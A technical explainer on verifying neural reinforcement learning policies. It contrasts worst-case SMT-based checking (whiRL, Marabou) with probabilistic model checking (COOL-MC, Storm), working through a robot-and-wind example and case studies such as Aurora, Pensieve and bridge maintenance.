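# Worst-case and probabilistic models of the environment in the verification of reinforcement learning policies

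## What is being verified, and what are the two ways to model an uncertain environment?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, adjusting it to increase the numerical reward it receives for its actions. The training produces a policy, a rule that maps each observed state to an action. The policy is usually a neural network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x) for an input x. Researchers have trained such networks to steer robots around obstacles and to set the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet.

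A policy that performs well in training can still act disastrously in a situation that training never produced. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) collected 780 policies for a small wheeled robot. Each had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so nobody had a reason to prefer one to another on that basis. They then analyzed the networks mathematically and found policies that could hit an obstacle or turn left and right forever. Trials on the physical robot confirmed these flaws.

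This kind of analysis, called verification, uses a mathematical model either to prove that a program meets a stated requirement or to produce a concrete case in which it fails. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for failures and is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee if it finds none.

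A proof of this sort holds for the model, which has to represent things the policy does not control, such as noisy sensors, failing motors and other vehicles. In the worst-case treatment, engineers allow every possible outcome and search for any sequence that ends badly. In the probabilistic treatment, they assign probabilities to the outcomes and compute how likely a bad ending is. The choice of treatment can change whether the same policy passes verification.

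### The loop between policy and environment

A policy π runs in a closed loop with its environment. At each step, the policy selects the action π(s) for the current state s, and the environment then moves to a next state, where the policy selects again. Most verification work assumes that the policy is deterministic and memoryless, meaning that it selects exactly one action and that the selection depends only on the current state. All the uncertainty then comes from the environment. A disturbance is anything in the next state that the policy does not determine.

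In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker model successful actions and faults separately. Their environment model E gives the state E(s, a) that follows when action a succeeds in state s. A fault model gives the probability of each possible outcome when the controller attempts a. In the simplest fault, the action fails to execute with probability p and the system stays in s; with probability 1 − p, the system moves to E(s, a). Another fault is the "sticky" action, which executes twice in a row with probability p.

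A run is a sequence of states that the loop can produce, and requirements are statements about runs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of each for Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends internet traffic. The safety property is that Aurora does not lower its sending rate when it observes excellent network conditions. The liveness property is that, if excellent conditions persist, Aurora eventually raises the rate. A finite run can refute the safety property, but refuting the liveness property takes an endless run in which conditions stay excellent and the rate never rises, because after any finite wait Aurora might still raise it.

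Many checks cover only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. A policy that passes a check with a horizon of 20 steps could still fail at step 21.

### Sets of outcomes and distributions over outcomes

Suppose the robot is in state s and attempts action a. A worst-case model gives only a set of possible next states. The choice among them is nondeterministic, meaning that any of them may occur and the model assigns them no probabilities. A probabilistic model gives a distribution, which assigns each next state a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The states with positive probability form the support of the distribution.

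Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, use the support to connect the two models. A modeller can turn any stochastic model into a nondeterministic one by deleting the probabilities and keeping the support. Going the other way requires information from outside the model, because the set {1, 3} does not show whether 1 is a rare outcome or the usual one.

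Often nobody can specify the environment's probabilities. Aminof and his co-authors mention cases where these are unavailable, change over time, or are hard to estimate, as when a robot meets an unexpected obstacle. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (2024) similarly associates nondeterminism with unknown operating environments and user behaviour, and probabilities with deliberate randomisation in an algorithm and measured failure rates of components.

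The standard probabilistic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function that assigns a distribution over next states to each state and available action. That distribution depends only on the current state and action. An MDP does not specify which action is chosen. As Gross (2026) describes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a policy π fixes the action in each state s, so only the distribution for π(s) remains. The result is the policy's induced Markov chain, a model in which each state has exactly one distribution over next states.

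An MDP can also contain choices that the policy does not make. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) notes that nondeterminism can represent interaction with an adversarial environment. For example, a modeller who has good failure statistics for a robot's motors but none for how people walk around it might use probabilities for the motor failures and nondeterministic choices for the people's movements. Fixing the robot's policy leaves the people's choices open, so the collision probability has a definite value only once a rule resolves those choices too. Such a rule is called an adversary, even when it represents something without hostile intent, such as wind. A safety check assumes the most harmful adversary, so its result is the maximum collision probability over all adversaries.

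If every disturbance is modeled as a nondeterministic choice, the model has no probabilities and the answer is binary. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) uses this setting, giving a state the value 0 if some policy avoids the failure states whichever outcomes occur, and 1 if no such policy exists. In a probabilistic model, the value can also lie between 0 and 1.

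### A robot, a wall and gusts of wind

A small example lets us compare the treatments on the same numbers. A robot moves along a row of cells, numbered by their distance from a wall. It starts in cell 3, and reaching cell 0 is a collision that ends the run. The policy always steers away from the wall, which moves the robot one cell outward, or keeps it in place if it is already in cell 3. In each step, a gust may instead carry the robot one cell closer to the wall.

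| Current cell | Next cell without a gust | Next cell with a gust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 (collision) |

The worst-case model contains only this table. From cell 2 the robot can move to cell 1 or cell 3, and there is no limit on how often gusts occur or how many occur in a row. In the probabilistic model, a gust occurs in each step with probability 0.1, independently of all other steps. From cell 2 the robot therefore moves to cell 3 with probability 0.9 and to cell 1 with probability 0.1. Both models permit the same runs, but the probabilistic model also assigns probabilities to them. It does so by assuming that gusts are independent, although real gusts tend to come in spells.

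If the robot had other actions, such as steering towards the wall, the MDP would include them, but the induced four-state Markov chain would not, because this policy never selects them. The safety property is that the robot does not reach cell 0 within a horizon of k steps. A worst-case verifier checks whether any permitted run violates this property, and a probabilistic verifier computes the total probability of the runs that do. The policy is deliberately trivial so that any difference between the two results must come from the model of the wind.

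### What the tools take in and return

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a query, which is a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, and looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. For a ReLU network, the constraints encode the network's weights, the range of inputs under study and the unwanted output. A query about several steps also has to describe how each state leads to the next. The solver returns SAT with a solution, or UNSAT if it proves that none exists. Because the query describes the failure, SAT means that the property is violated, and the solution is a concrete bad case, called a witness, that an engineer can replay. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy network whose two inputs both lie between 1 and 2, with an output of −1 or less as the failure. The answer is UNSAT because the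 output equals f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ come from ReLUs and so cannot be negative. In larger networks, the solver splits the problem into cases, since each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and all the constraints are linear within one combination of cases. The robot policies of Amir and colleagues have 32 ReLUs, which makes about 4.3 billion combinations. Solvers such as the one described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) therefore tighten the bounds on each ReLU first, which often shows that one of its two cases is impossible.

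A probabilistic model checker takes a Markov model and a property, and determines whether the probability of the property lies above (or below) a given threshold. It can also return the probability itself, to within a guaranteed precision (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). A typical property is P≤0.01(◇ collision), which means that the probability of eventually colliding is at most 0.01. The best-known tools are PRISM, which also gave its name to a common modelling language, and Storm. Gross uses COOL-MC to check neural policies with Storm. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, runs the network in every state it can reach, and adds only the next states that the selected action allows. Storm then computes the probability numerically on the finished chain. Storm never handles the network's weights, whereas they make up most of the problem given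 to an SMT solver. But COOL-MC has to visit the reachable states one by one, so there must be finitely many of them, while a single SMT query can cover a continuous range of inputs.

When the exact model is too large for either kind of tool, verifiers often replace it with an over-approximation, a simplified model that contains every behaviour of the original and possibly more. Bacci and Parker group the infinitely many states of a controller into boxes, each covering an interval of values for every state variable. The grouping introduces choices that do not exist in the real system, because a box may contain states in which the policy acts differently. They let an adversary make these choices, so the maximum failure probability in the simplified model is an upper bound on the true one. If the bound is low enough, the controller is acceptably safe. A high bound is inconclusive, because the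 extra behaviours may have raised it. An analysis is called conservative if it rejects, or cannot confirm, systems that are acceptably safe.

### How a 2026 survey sorts the methods

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts the literature along three axes. The first is whether a method is "formal" or "probabilistic". In the survey's terms, formal methods require the policy to be safe for every input in a given region, while probabilistic methods estimate how likely the policy is to do something unsafe. The second axis is temporal scope. Step-wise methods examine a single decision and need no model of the environment, while multi-step methods examine whole runs. The third is the strength of the guarantee.

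All but one of the formal methods in the survey's comparison table are step-wise, and the exception comes from control theory. The table lists Marabou as step-wise, although Wu and colleagues report that researchers have used it to find endless loops in robot navigation, which requires a query about several decisions in a row. The survey identifies scalability as the main bottleneck for multi-step work and notes that this work has no standardised benchmarks.

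The survey's first axis closely matches the distinction between worst-case and probabilistic models of the environment, but not exactly, because its probabilistic class includes methods where the randomness is in the verifier rather than the environment. One group of methods maps the inputs for which a network selects an unsafe action. The survey gives a comparison for a network from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with no wind or sensor noise involved. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region, while a sampling method called RF-ProVe covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

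Other methods in the class do model a random environment but sample runs from it. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) treats this as a separate technique, statistical model checking, which gives approximate results with statistical guarantees of their accuracy. For the robot and the wall, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that 18,445 independent simulated runs are enough to estimate the collision probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so rare failures, which need a small margin, take much more computation to estimate. Storm's computation on the induced Markov chain uses no samples, so its result has a small numerical error but no confidence level. Kwiatkowska et al. count such computations as formal verification, so in their terminology a method can be both formal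 and probabilistic. The survey's first axis has no obvious place for that combination, and the survey cites neither COOL-MC nor the work of Bacci and Parker.

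## How does an SMT query turn noise into worst-case choices?

An SMT query about several decisions has to include the disturbances that occur between them. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built such queries with whiRL, a tool that passes them to the solver Marabou. They tried it on Aurora and two other neural controllers for computer systems.

### Building the query

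A query about k steps contains k copies of the policy network, all with the same weights, because the policy runs once per step. Further constraints require the input to each copy to be a state the environment can produce from the previous state and action.

For the robot and the wall, let x₀ be the starting cell and xₜ the cell after t steps. Each step also needs a variable for the wind, gₜ, which is 1 if a gust occurs and 0 if not. The query consists of these constraints, with t running from 0 to k − 1:

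- Start: x₀ = 3.
- Policy: aₜ = π(xₜ), where one copy of the network computes the intended move aₜ. For this policy the move is always +1, one cell outward.
- Wind: gₜ is 0 or 1.
- Movement: if gₜ = 0, then xₜ₊₁ = min(3, xₜ + aₜ). If gₜ = 1, then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.
- Failure: at least one of x₁, …, xₖ is 0.

The minimum can be written with another ReLU, because min(3, z) = 3 − max(0, 3 − z). Any solution to the query describes a run with a collision.

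Every step has its own wind variable, because a single variable for the whole run would cover only constant gusts and constant calm. Engineers can encode other disturbances in the same way. If a sensor is off by up to 0.1, the network's input becomes xₜ + eₜ, where eₜ may take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The query contains no other information about the noise. A normal distribution gives some probability to errors of any size, so a modeller has to choose a cut-off before encoding it.

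When an environment is too complicated to describe exactly, Eliyahu and colleagues use an over-approximation. An UNSAT result still holds for the real system, but a witness may contain a step that the real environment would never produce.

Each extra step adds a lot of computation. If the network has n ReLUs, the number of case combinations grows from 2ⁿ for one step to 2ᵏⁿ for k steps in the worst case. Aurora's network has 48 ReLUs, so a five-step query contains 240.

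### Why UNSAT covers every sequence of gusts

| Horizon k | Cells the robot can occupy after k steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | UNSAT |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | UNSAT |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | SAT |

At three steps, the solver returns the witness g₀ = g₁ = g₂ = 1, a gust at every step, which moves the robot from cell 3 through cells 2 and 1 to cell 0. No other three-step sequence causes a collision, because a gust moves the robot only one cell and the wall is three cells away. Every longer horizon also gives SAT because it includes this run.

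The safety property requires that no sequence of gusts leads to a collision. Its negation is that some sequence does, and the solver can choose any values of the wind variables to make that true. It returns whichever bad run it finds, not necessarily the most damaging or the likeliest, so the common description of the solver as an opponent who controls the weather is slightly misleading. The worst-case guarantee comes from UNSAT, which requires the solver to rule out all 2ᵏ wind sequences.

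The query doesn't assume that gusts are independent. The UNSAT result at two steps holds whether gusts come in spells, alternate with calm, or occur only when the robot is near the wall. It even holds against an adversary that watches the robot and times each gust accordingly. Because the policy is deterministic, any plan the adversary follows produces one sequence of gusts, which the query already includes.

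The result depends on the assumed strength of the wind but not on how often gusts occur. If a gust could carry the robot two cells, the two-step query would be SAT. The three-step query is SAT whether the probability of a gust is 0.1 or one in a million.

### From a fixed horizon to all time

Bounded model checking, a standard technique, searches for a bad run while raising k step by step. It finds any violation that occurs within k steps, but an UNSAT result doesn't rule out later violations. For liveness properties, whiRL looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good state, because the system could repeat that loop forever.

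In whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues added k-induction, a method for proving that a property holds for all time. For a safety property, the proof has two parts. Bounded model checking first shows that no run reaches a bad state in its first k steps. A further query then shows that k safe states in a row can never lead to a bad one, even if the sequence starts in an arbitrary state. Together these rule out a first bad state at any time, since it would have to come either within the first k steps or after k safe states. If the further query is SAT, the result may be inconclusive, because the sequence might start in a state the system never reaches.

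For a liveness property, the query looks for k consecutive states of which none is good:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ such that T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) for every i < k, and no xᵢ is good.

Here T(x, x′) means that the system can move from x to x′ in one step. If the query is UNSAT, every stretch of k states contains a good one, so good states recur forever.

Suppose we want to prove that the robot always gets back to cell 3 in calm weather. We set every gₜ to 0 and let the robot start in any of cells 1 to 3. With k = 2 the query is SAT, because the robot can go from cell 1 to cell 2. With k = 3 it is UNSAT, because the robot can then only continue to cell 3. This query covers only three states, but it proves the property for endless runs. If we allow gusts again, the proof fails for every k, because a gust can move the robot from cell 2 to cell 1, a calm step moves it back, and this can go on forever.

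whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two techniques. It raises k until bounded model checking finds a violation, k-induction finds a proof, or time runs out.

### What the proofs about Aurora assume

Aurora's input is ten observations of the network, each with three statistics. The latency gradient shows whether delays are growing or shrinking. The latency ratio compares the current delay with the smallest one so far. The sending ratio is the rate at which packets leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive. At each step a new observation replaces the oldest, so consecutive inputs share nine.

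Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties. In the table, the margin of 0.01 comes from the earlier formulation by Eliyahu and colleagues.

| | Excellent conditions | Poor conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Latency gradient | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Latency ratio | 1 to 1.01 | 1 to 1.01 |
| Sending ratio | exactly 1 | 2 or more |
| Property | Aurora eventually raises its rate | Aurora eventually lowers its rate |
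| Proof | k = 2, a few seconds | k = 5, about 4.5 hours |

The solver may choose any values within these ranges, and the values can differ between observations. The query about poor conditions covers five overlapping inputs, which contain 14 observations in total and leave 42 numbers free. Bounded model checking alone had not settled this property. Eliyahu and colleagues found no violation for k up to 8, and their search timed out at k = 9 after 24 hours.

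The proofs also show that Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions in excellent conditions, and lowers it at least once in any five in poor conditions. It does not always lower its rate immediately. Eliyahu and colleagues had found a case in which Aurora kept its rate steady despite heavy packet loss.

The proof for excellent conditions conflicts with another of their findings, a loop of length two in which Aurora, in the same conditions, keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum. Such a loop would be a solution to the k = 2 query, so the two results cannot both be right about the same network and property. The networks may have differed, since Aurora originally used another activation function and had to be retrained with ReLUs. Or the proof may concern a weaker property that the earlier work had left open, that Aurora does not keep its rate constant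 forever.

Even if we accept both proofs, their results depend heavily on the assumed network conditions. A single delay measurement 2% above the minimum stays in Aurora's input for ten decisions, and the proofs cover none of them. On a connection where this happens once in every ten observations, the proofs never apply. The "poor" conditions combine heavy packet loss with almost no extra delay, as on links with little buffer space, which drop excess packets at once. On a link with large buffers, packets queue up and delays grow, so the conditions fall outside the proof.

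Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc" and suggest searching for the ranges in which a property holds. whiRL 2.0 does this by binary search, narrowing or widening a range until the result changes between SAT and UNSAT. Amir and colleagues applied it to several versions of Aurora that had earned similar rewards in training. Some always lowered their rate when the past sending ratios lay between 1 and some limit M, but not when the limit was slightly higher. Others failed only if the highest past ratio was at least twice the lowest. A small change in the assumed range can therefore reverse the result, and the critical range differs between policies with similar training rewards.

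Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, object that whiRL and similar tools check only the states around individual points that an expert has to pick by hand. Their tool, diffRL, compares two copies of the network. One receives a state x from a broad operating range, and the other receives x + s, where s is a small measurement error. The solver can choose both x and s, and it finds a violation if some pair makes the two actions differ by more than a set tolerance. This covers many more states than the narrow ranges in the Aurora proofs, but it compares single decisions, so it cannot show whether Aurora eventually corrects a mistake.

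### Pensieve and DeepRM

The objection fits whiRL's analysis of Pensieve better than its analysis of Aurora. Pensieve selects the resolution for each four-second piece of a streamed video. Amir and colleagues proved that it does not select the highest resolution when downloads are slow and only four seconds of video remain in the buffer. They defined slow downloads as taking 4 to 15 seconds per piece, but each query gives all eight past downloads the same duration, which is like using one wind variable for the whole run. They ran the query for 4.0 seconds, 4.1 seconds and so on, which took about 20 minutes in total. They did not check a connection whose downloads alternate between 5 and 12 seconds.

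This restriction exists because Pensieve's input includes both download times and throughput, which is size divided by time. Most network verifiers cannot express this nonlinear relation, so Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of the two quantities.

The analysis of DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs, needed much weaker assumptions. Amir and colleagues let the share of resources in use take any value from 0 to 100% and filled the queue with five identical jobs. They proved that DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even when no resources are free and waiting is the only sensible action. Earlier queries had found only individual examples of this mistake.

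### Branching environments and the limits of proof

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment's choices as branches of a tree. After each action, the environment can move to any of up to b next states, so k steps produce up to bᵏ paths. Instead of an SMT solver, the paper's tool uses mixed-integer linear programming, which solves linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding is similar, with a variable that is 0 or 1 for each possible outcome, like gₜ for the gusts. The tool can put all paths into one large program or write a separate program for each path and solve these in parallel.

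A tree also allows requirements that combine "every path" with "some path". For example, an engineer could require that, whatever happens in the next step, the robot still has some way to reach its goal.

No algorithm can decide, for every system of this type, whether all runs eventually reach a given set of states. The proof shows that such a system can imitate any computer program. Two real numbers in the state store the program's memory in their decimal digits, and multiplying or dividing them by 10 moves from one memory cell to the next. An algorithm for the verification problem could then decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The verification problem is undecidable even if the environment is deterministic. Therefore, k-induction must fail on some systems, however large k becomes.

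With a fixed horizon, the problem is always solvable. Checking a bounded safety property is coNP-complete, so a violation is easy to confirm once found, but all known methods for ruling violations out take exponential time in the worst case. For requirements that mix "every path" and "some path", the problem is PSPACE-hard and lies in coNEXPTIME, a class in which confirming a violation can itself take exponential time.

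Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one. The other two corners are holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves either in the direction it chose or in one of the two directions at right angles to it. The standard version gives each of these three directions a probability of one third. They drop the probabilities and keep only the set of three outcomes.

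They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and checked it for horizons of up to ten steps. The agent never fell into a hole, whichever way it slipped. With separate programs for the paths, the ten-step proof took 111 seconds. Each of the last few steps roughly tripled the time, as expected with three outcomes per step. With a single large program, the tool could not finish the nine-step proof within an hour.

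The agent failed the other requirement, which was to be at the goal after k steps on every path. No policy could meet this requirement, so the failure is little evidence of the policy's quality. In the starting corner, every action has at least one outcome that pushes the agent against the edge of the grid and leaves it where it is, and the environment can choose that outcome every time. If the agent tries to move down, for instance, it stays put only when it slips left. With equal probabilities, this would happen ten times in a row about once in 59,000 attempts, but one such path is enough to fail the worst-case requirement.

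### Agents with memory

The decisions of all these policies depend only on the current input. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. The constraints then have to link the memory as well as the state between consecutive copies of the network.

To prove that a property holds at all times, the tool looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. In one experiment, a policy had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The tool proved in about ten seconds that the pole's angle would never exceed 4.5 degrees. The proof applies to a simplified version of the physics, because the solver needs piecewise-linear equations.

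Another experiment checked the tilt of a simulated lunar lander, with wind as a nondeterministic choice. Checks at a horizon of ten steps took between seven and nine minutes. An earlier method for recurrent networks had exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at six steps.

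## How does a probabilistic model checker compute a policy's failure probability?

COOL-MC builds the Markov chain induced by a policy and passes it to the model checker Storm, which computes the probability of failure. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) designed the tool so that engineers can check a policy at any point during its training.

### Building the Markov chain

The engineer first writes the environment as an MDP in the PRISM language. The model of the robot and the wall is short and includes a second action, steering towards the wall, which the policy never selects.

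```
mdp
module robot
  x : [0..3] init 3;
  [away]    x>0 -> 0.9:(x'=min(3,x+1)) + 0.1:(x'=x-1);
  [towards] x>0 -> 1.0:(x'=x-1);
  [stop]    x=0 -> 1.0:(x'=0);
endmodule
label "collision" = x=0;
```

The variable x is the robot's current cell, and x' is its next cell. Each line that begins with an action name in square brackets gives the condition under which the action is available and, after the arrow, the probability of each outcome. Steering towards the wall always moves the robot one cell inward, with or without a gust.

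COOL-MC starts in cell 3 and runs the network on the state's variables. The action with the largest output is "away", so COOL-MC adds a transition back to cell 3 with probability 0.9 and one to cell 2 with probability 0.1. It repeats this in cell 2, which adds cell 1, and in cell 1, which adds the collision state. No new states appear after that, so the chain is complete.

If the network selects an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The computed probability therefore describes the policy together with this rule, and it applies to the real controller only if the controller follows the same rule.

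### Properties in PCTL

Engineers state the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts bounds on the probability that a run meets some condition. Here are two examples:

- P≤0.01(◇≤10 collision): the probability of a collision within ten steps is at most 0.01.
- P≥0.99(¬collision U goal): with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. The letter U stands for "until".

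A reward function can penalise collisions, but Gross points out that training then trades the penalty off against progress and does not enforce a bound on their probability. If the engineer writes P=? instead of a bound, Storm returns the probability itself.

### The gust example by hand

Let vₖ(s) be the probability that the robot hits the wall within k steps if it is now in cell s. In cell 0 the collision has already happened, so vₖ(0) = 1 for every k. In the other cells v₀(s) = 0, because no steps remain. For every other case, the model checker uses the recursion

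vₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. After one step the robot is in s′ and has k − 1 steps left, so the formula averages the remaining risk over the places where the robot may be. For the three cells, this gives:

- vₖ(3) = 0.9 · vₖ₋₁(3) + 0.1 · vₖ₋₁(2)
- vₖ(2) = 0.9 · vₖ₋₁(3) + 0.1 · vₖ₋₁(1)
- vₖ(1) = 0.9 · vₖ₋₁(2) + 0.1

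| Steps k | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.0118 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.0175 | 0.0078 |
| 1,000 | 0.665 | 0.629 | 0.625 |

The robot starts in cell 3, and its probability of colliding within three steps is 0.001. This is the probability of three gusts in a row, which is the run that the SMT solver returned as its witness. The first PCTL property holds because the collision probability within its horizon is 0.0078, which is below 0.01. The property would still hold with a horizon of 12 steps, but not with 13.

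Without a horizon, the collision probability is 1, because three gusts in a row cause a collision from any cell and will eventually occur. This holds for any positive gust probability, so the average time to a collision is more informative. If hₛ is the mean number of steps to a collision from cell s, then h₃ = 1 + 0.9h₃ + 0.1h₂, h₂ = 1 + 0.9h₃ + 0.1h₁ and h₁ = 1 + 0.9h₂. The solution is h₃ = 1,020, h₂ = 1,010 and h₁ = 910. The robot has an average of 910 steps left even next to the wall, because it moves from there to cell 2 with probability 0.9.

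### Policies that randomise or leave a choice open

Many training algorithms produce a policy that draws its action at random, with probability π(a|s) for action a in state s. The chain can absorb this randomness. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add the next states of every action that has positive probability and weight each transition by the probability of the action:

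P(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) · Tr(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over the actions and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability in the MDP that action a leads from s to s′. Suppose the robot steers towards the wall 5% of the time. It then moves inward with probability 0.95 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.145 instead of 0.1, and the mean time to a collision falls from 1,020 steps to about 342.

A shortcut is to check only the policy's most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker compared this with checking the full chain on Crazy Climber, a simplified video game in which a climber has to avoid falling objects. The shortcut gave a collision probability of 0 and the full chain gave 1, so the shortcut can be badly wrong. The full chain had five times as many states and took 22 minutes instead of two and a half. In another game, where a chicken crosses a road, both methods gave a success probability of 0.7. The climber's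 result of 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the policy makes mistakes often. The query had no horizon, so, as with the robot, even a rare mistake may make a collision certain eventually.

A permissive policy allows several actions in a state without assigning them probabilities. Gross, Jansen and colleagues use such policies to model poor sensors. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, they allow every action that the network would select at any of the three. The result is still an MDP because the choice among the allowed actions is left open. Storm does not accept a plain P=? query for it, so the engineer has to request the minimum (Pmin=?) or maximum (Pmax=?) probability. The recursion then takes the smallest or largest value over the allowed actions at each step.

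Suppose the robot's policy allows both actions in cell 3 and only "away" elsewhere. The minimum collision probability within three steps is still 0.001. The maximum is 0.01, because the robot can steer into cell 2 without a gust, and two gusts are then enough to cause a collision. Any way of choosing between the two actions gives a probability within this range.

### What determines the cost

COOL-MC only runs the network, so a larger network makes each run slower but does not add cases to search, whereas extra ReLUs in an SMT query do. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the time needed to compute the probability grows polynomially with the size of the probabilistic model.

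In a case study on bridge maintenance, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons that maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each year the network selects one of four measures for each bridge, from doing nothing to replacement, and pays for them from a budget that refills every four years. The check covered 27,856 separate states and took 51 seconds. The five-step proof about Aurora took about 4.5 hours for a network with only 48 ReLUs, but it covered continuous ranges of inputs rather than separate states.

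The table shows results from the bridge study and from Gross, Jansen and colleagues, who used a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the avoidance game, an agent must dodge two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Environment | States in the full MDP | States in the chain | Result for the policy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (4 × 4) | 17 | 14 | Falls into the water: 0.18 | 0.3 seconds |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Runs out of fuel: 0 | 5 seconds |
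| Bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | A bridge fails: 0.0355 | 51 seconds |
| Avoidance (10 × 10) | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | Mean time to collision: 471 steps | 56 minutes |
| Avoidance (12 × 12) | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | None, out of memory | – |

In the taxi model, fixing the policy gives a chain with 34 times fewer states than the MDP. In the avoidance game, it removes only 7% of the states, because the policy controls the agent but not the obstacles. The agent and the two obstacles can each be in any of 100 cells, which gives 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations. Fixing the policy also removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough to fit the 10 × 10 game into memory when Storm could not handle the full MDP. But a third obstacle would raise the number of states to 100 million. This growth, known as state explosion, limits the method far more than the size of the network does.

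Which states the chain includes also depends on the question, because COOL-MC stops exploring wherever the answer is already known. It needed only 5,174 states to compute a 36% probability that at least one bridge falls into poor condition.

### Comparing a policy with the best possible one

If the full MDP fits into memory, Storm can also compute the best probability that any policy could achieve. For the bridges, the lowest possible failure probability is 0. Gross describes the policy's 3.55% as slightly above this minimum, but an avoidable one-in-28 chance of losing a bridge is hard to call slight. The policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of ever using up its budget, so it seems to let bridges fail while money is left. The substitution rule may contribute to this, because the first action in alphabetical order is to do nothing on all three bridges, so a policy that orders repairs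 slightly over budget gets none.

On Frozen Lake, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.822, so the lowest possible probability of falling into the water is 0.178. The trained policy's failure probability of 0.18 is close to this minimum. No policy could meet a requirement of at most 0.1, so retraining could not achieve it.

In a separate study, Gross applied this measure to policy networks that language models had written directly, without training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro read the PRISM code and wrote out all the weights of a small network as numbers. Each model did this three times for each of three environments: Frozen Lake, a taxi that has to complete two jobs, and a simple stock market. All 18 networks came within 0.0001 of the best possible probability on the first attempt.

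The study also shows why checking decisions one by one can be misleading. Two of the taxi networks selected an optimal action in only 39% of the states, yet they completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. Another test used a stricter requirement, that the taxi never carries a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1 although it selected optimal actions in only 38% of the states. The language model then corrected the network using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After the language model received Storm's result, it repaired the network in one round.

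A result also covers only the task in the model. When Gross added a third job, four of the six taxi networks completed it with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed this difference, since it ends when the second job is done. All these networks and environments were small. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the environments had at most 16,496 states.

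### When the computed number is wrong

With a fixed horizon, the recursion ends after k rounds and leaves only rounding errors. Without one, tools commonly use value iteration, which repeats the same recursion, usually until no value changes by more than a small tolerance in one round. But values that change slowly can still be far from their limit. With a tolerance of 0.001, value iteration would stop after seven rounds for the robot and return a collision probability of 0.0048, when the correct value is 1. PRISM and Storm avoid this particular error because they first search the model's graph for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1.

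Model checkers can still return wrong probabilities. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested a 41-state model whose correct probability is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another model checker, MRMC, returned 0. PRISM's manual page *Solution methods and options* still lists value iteration as the default for MDPs, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

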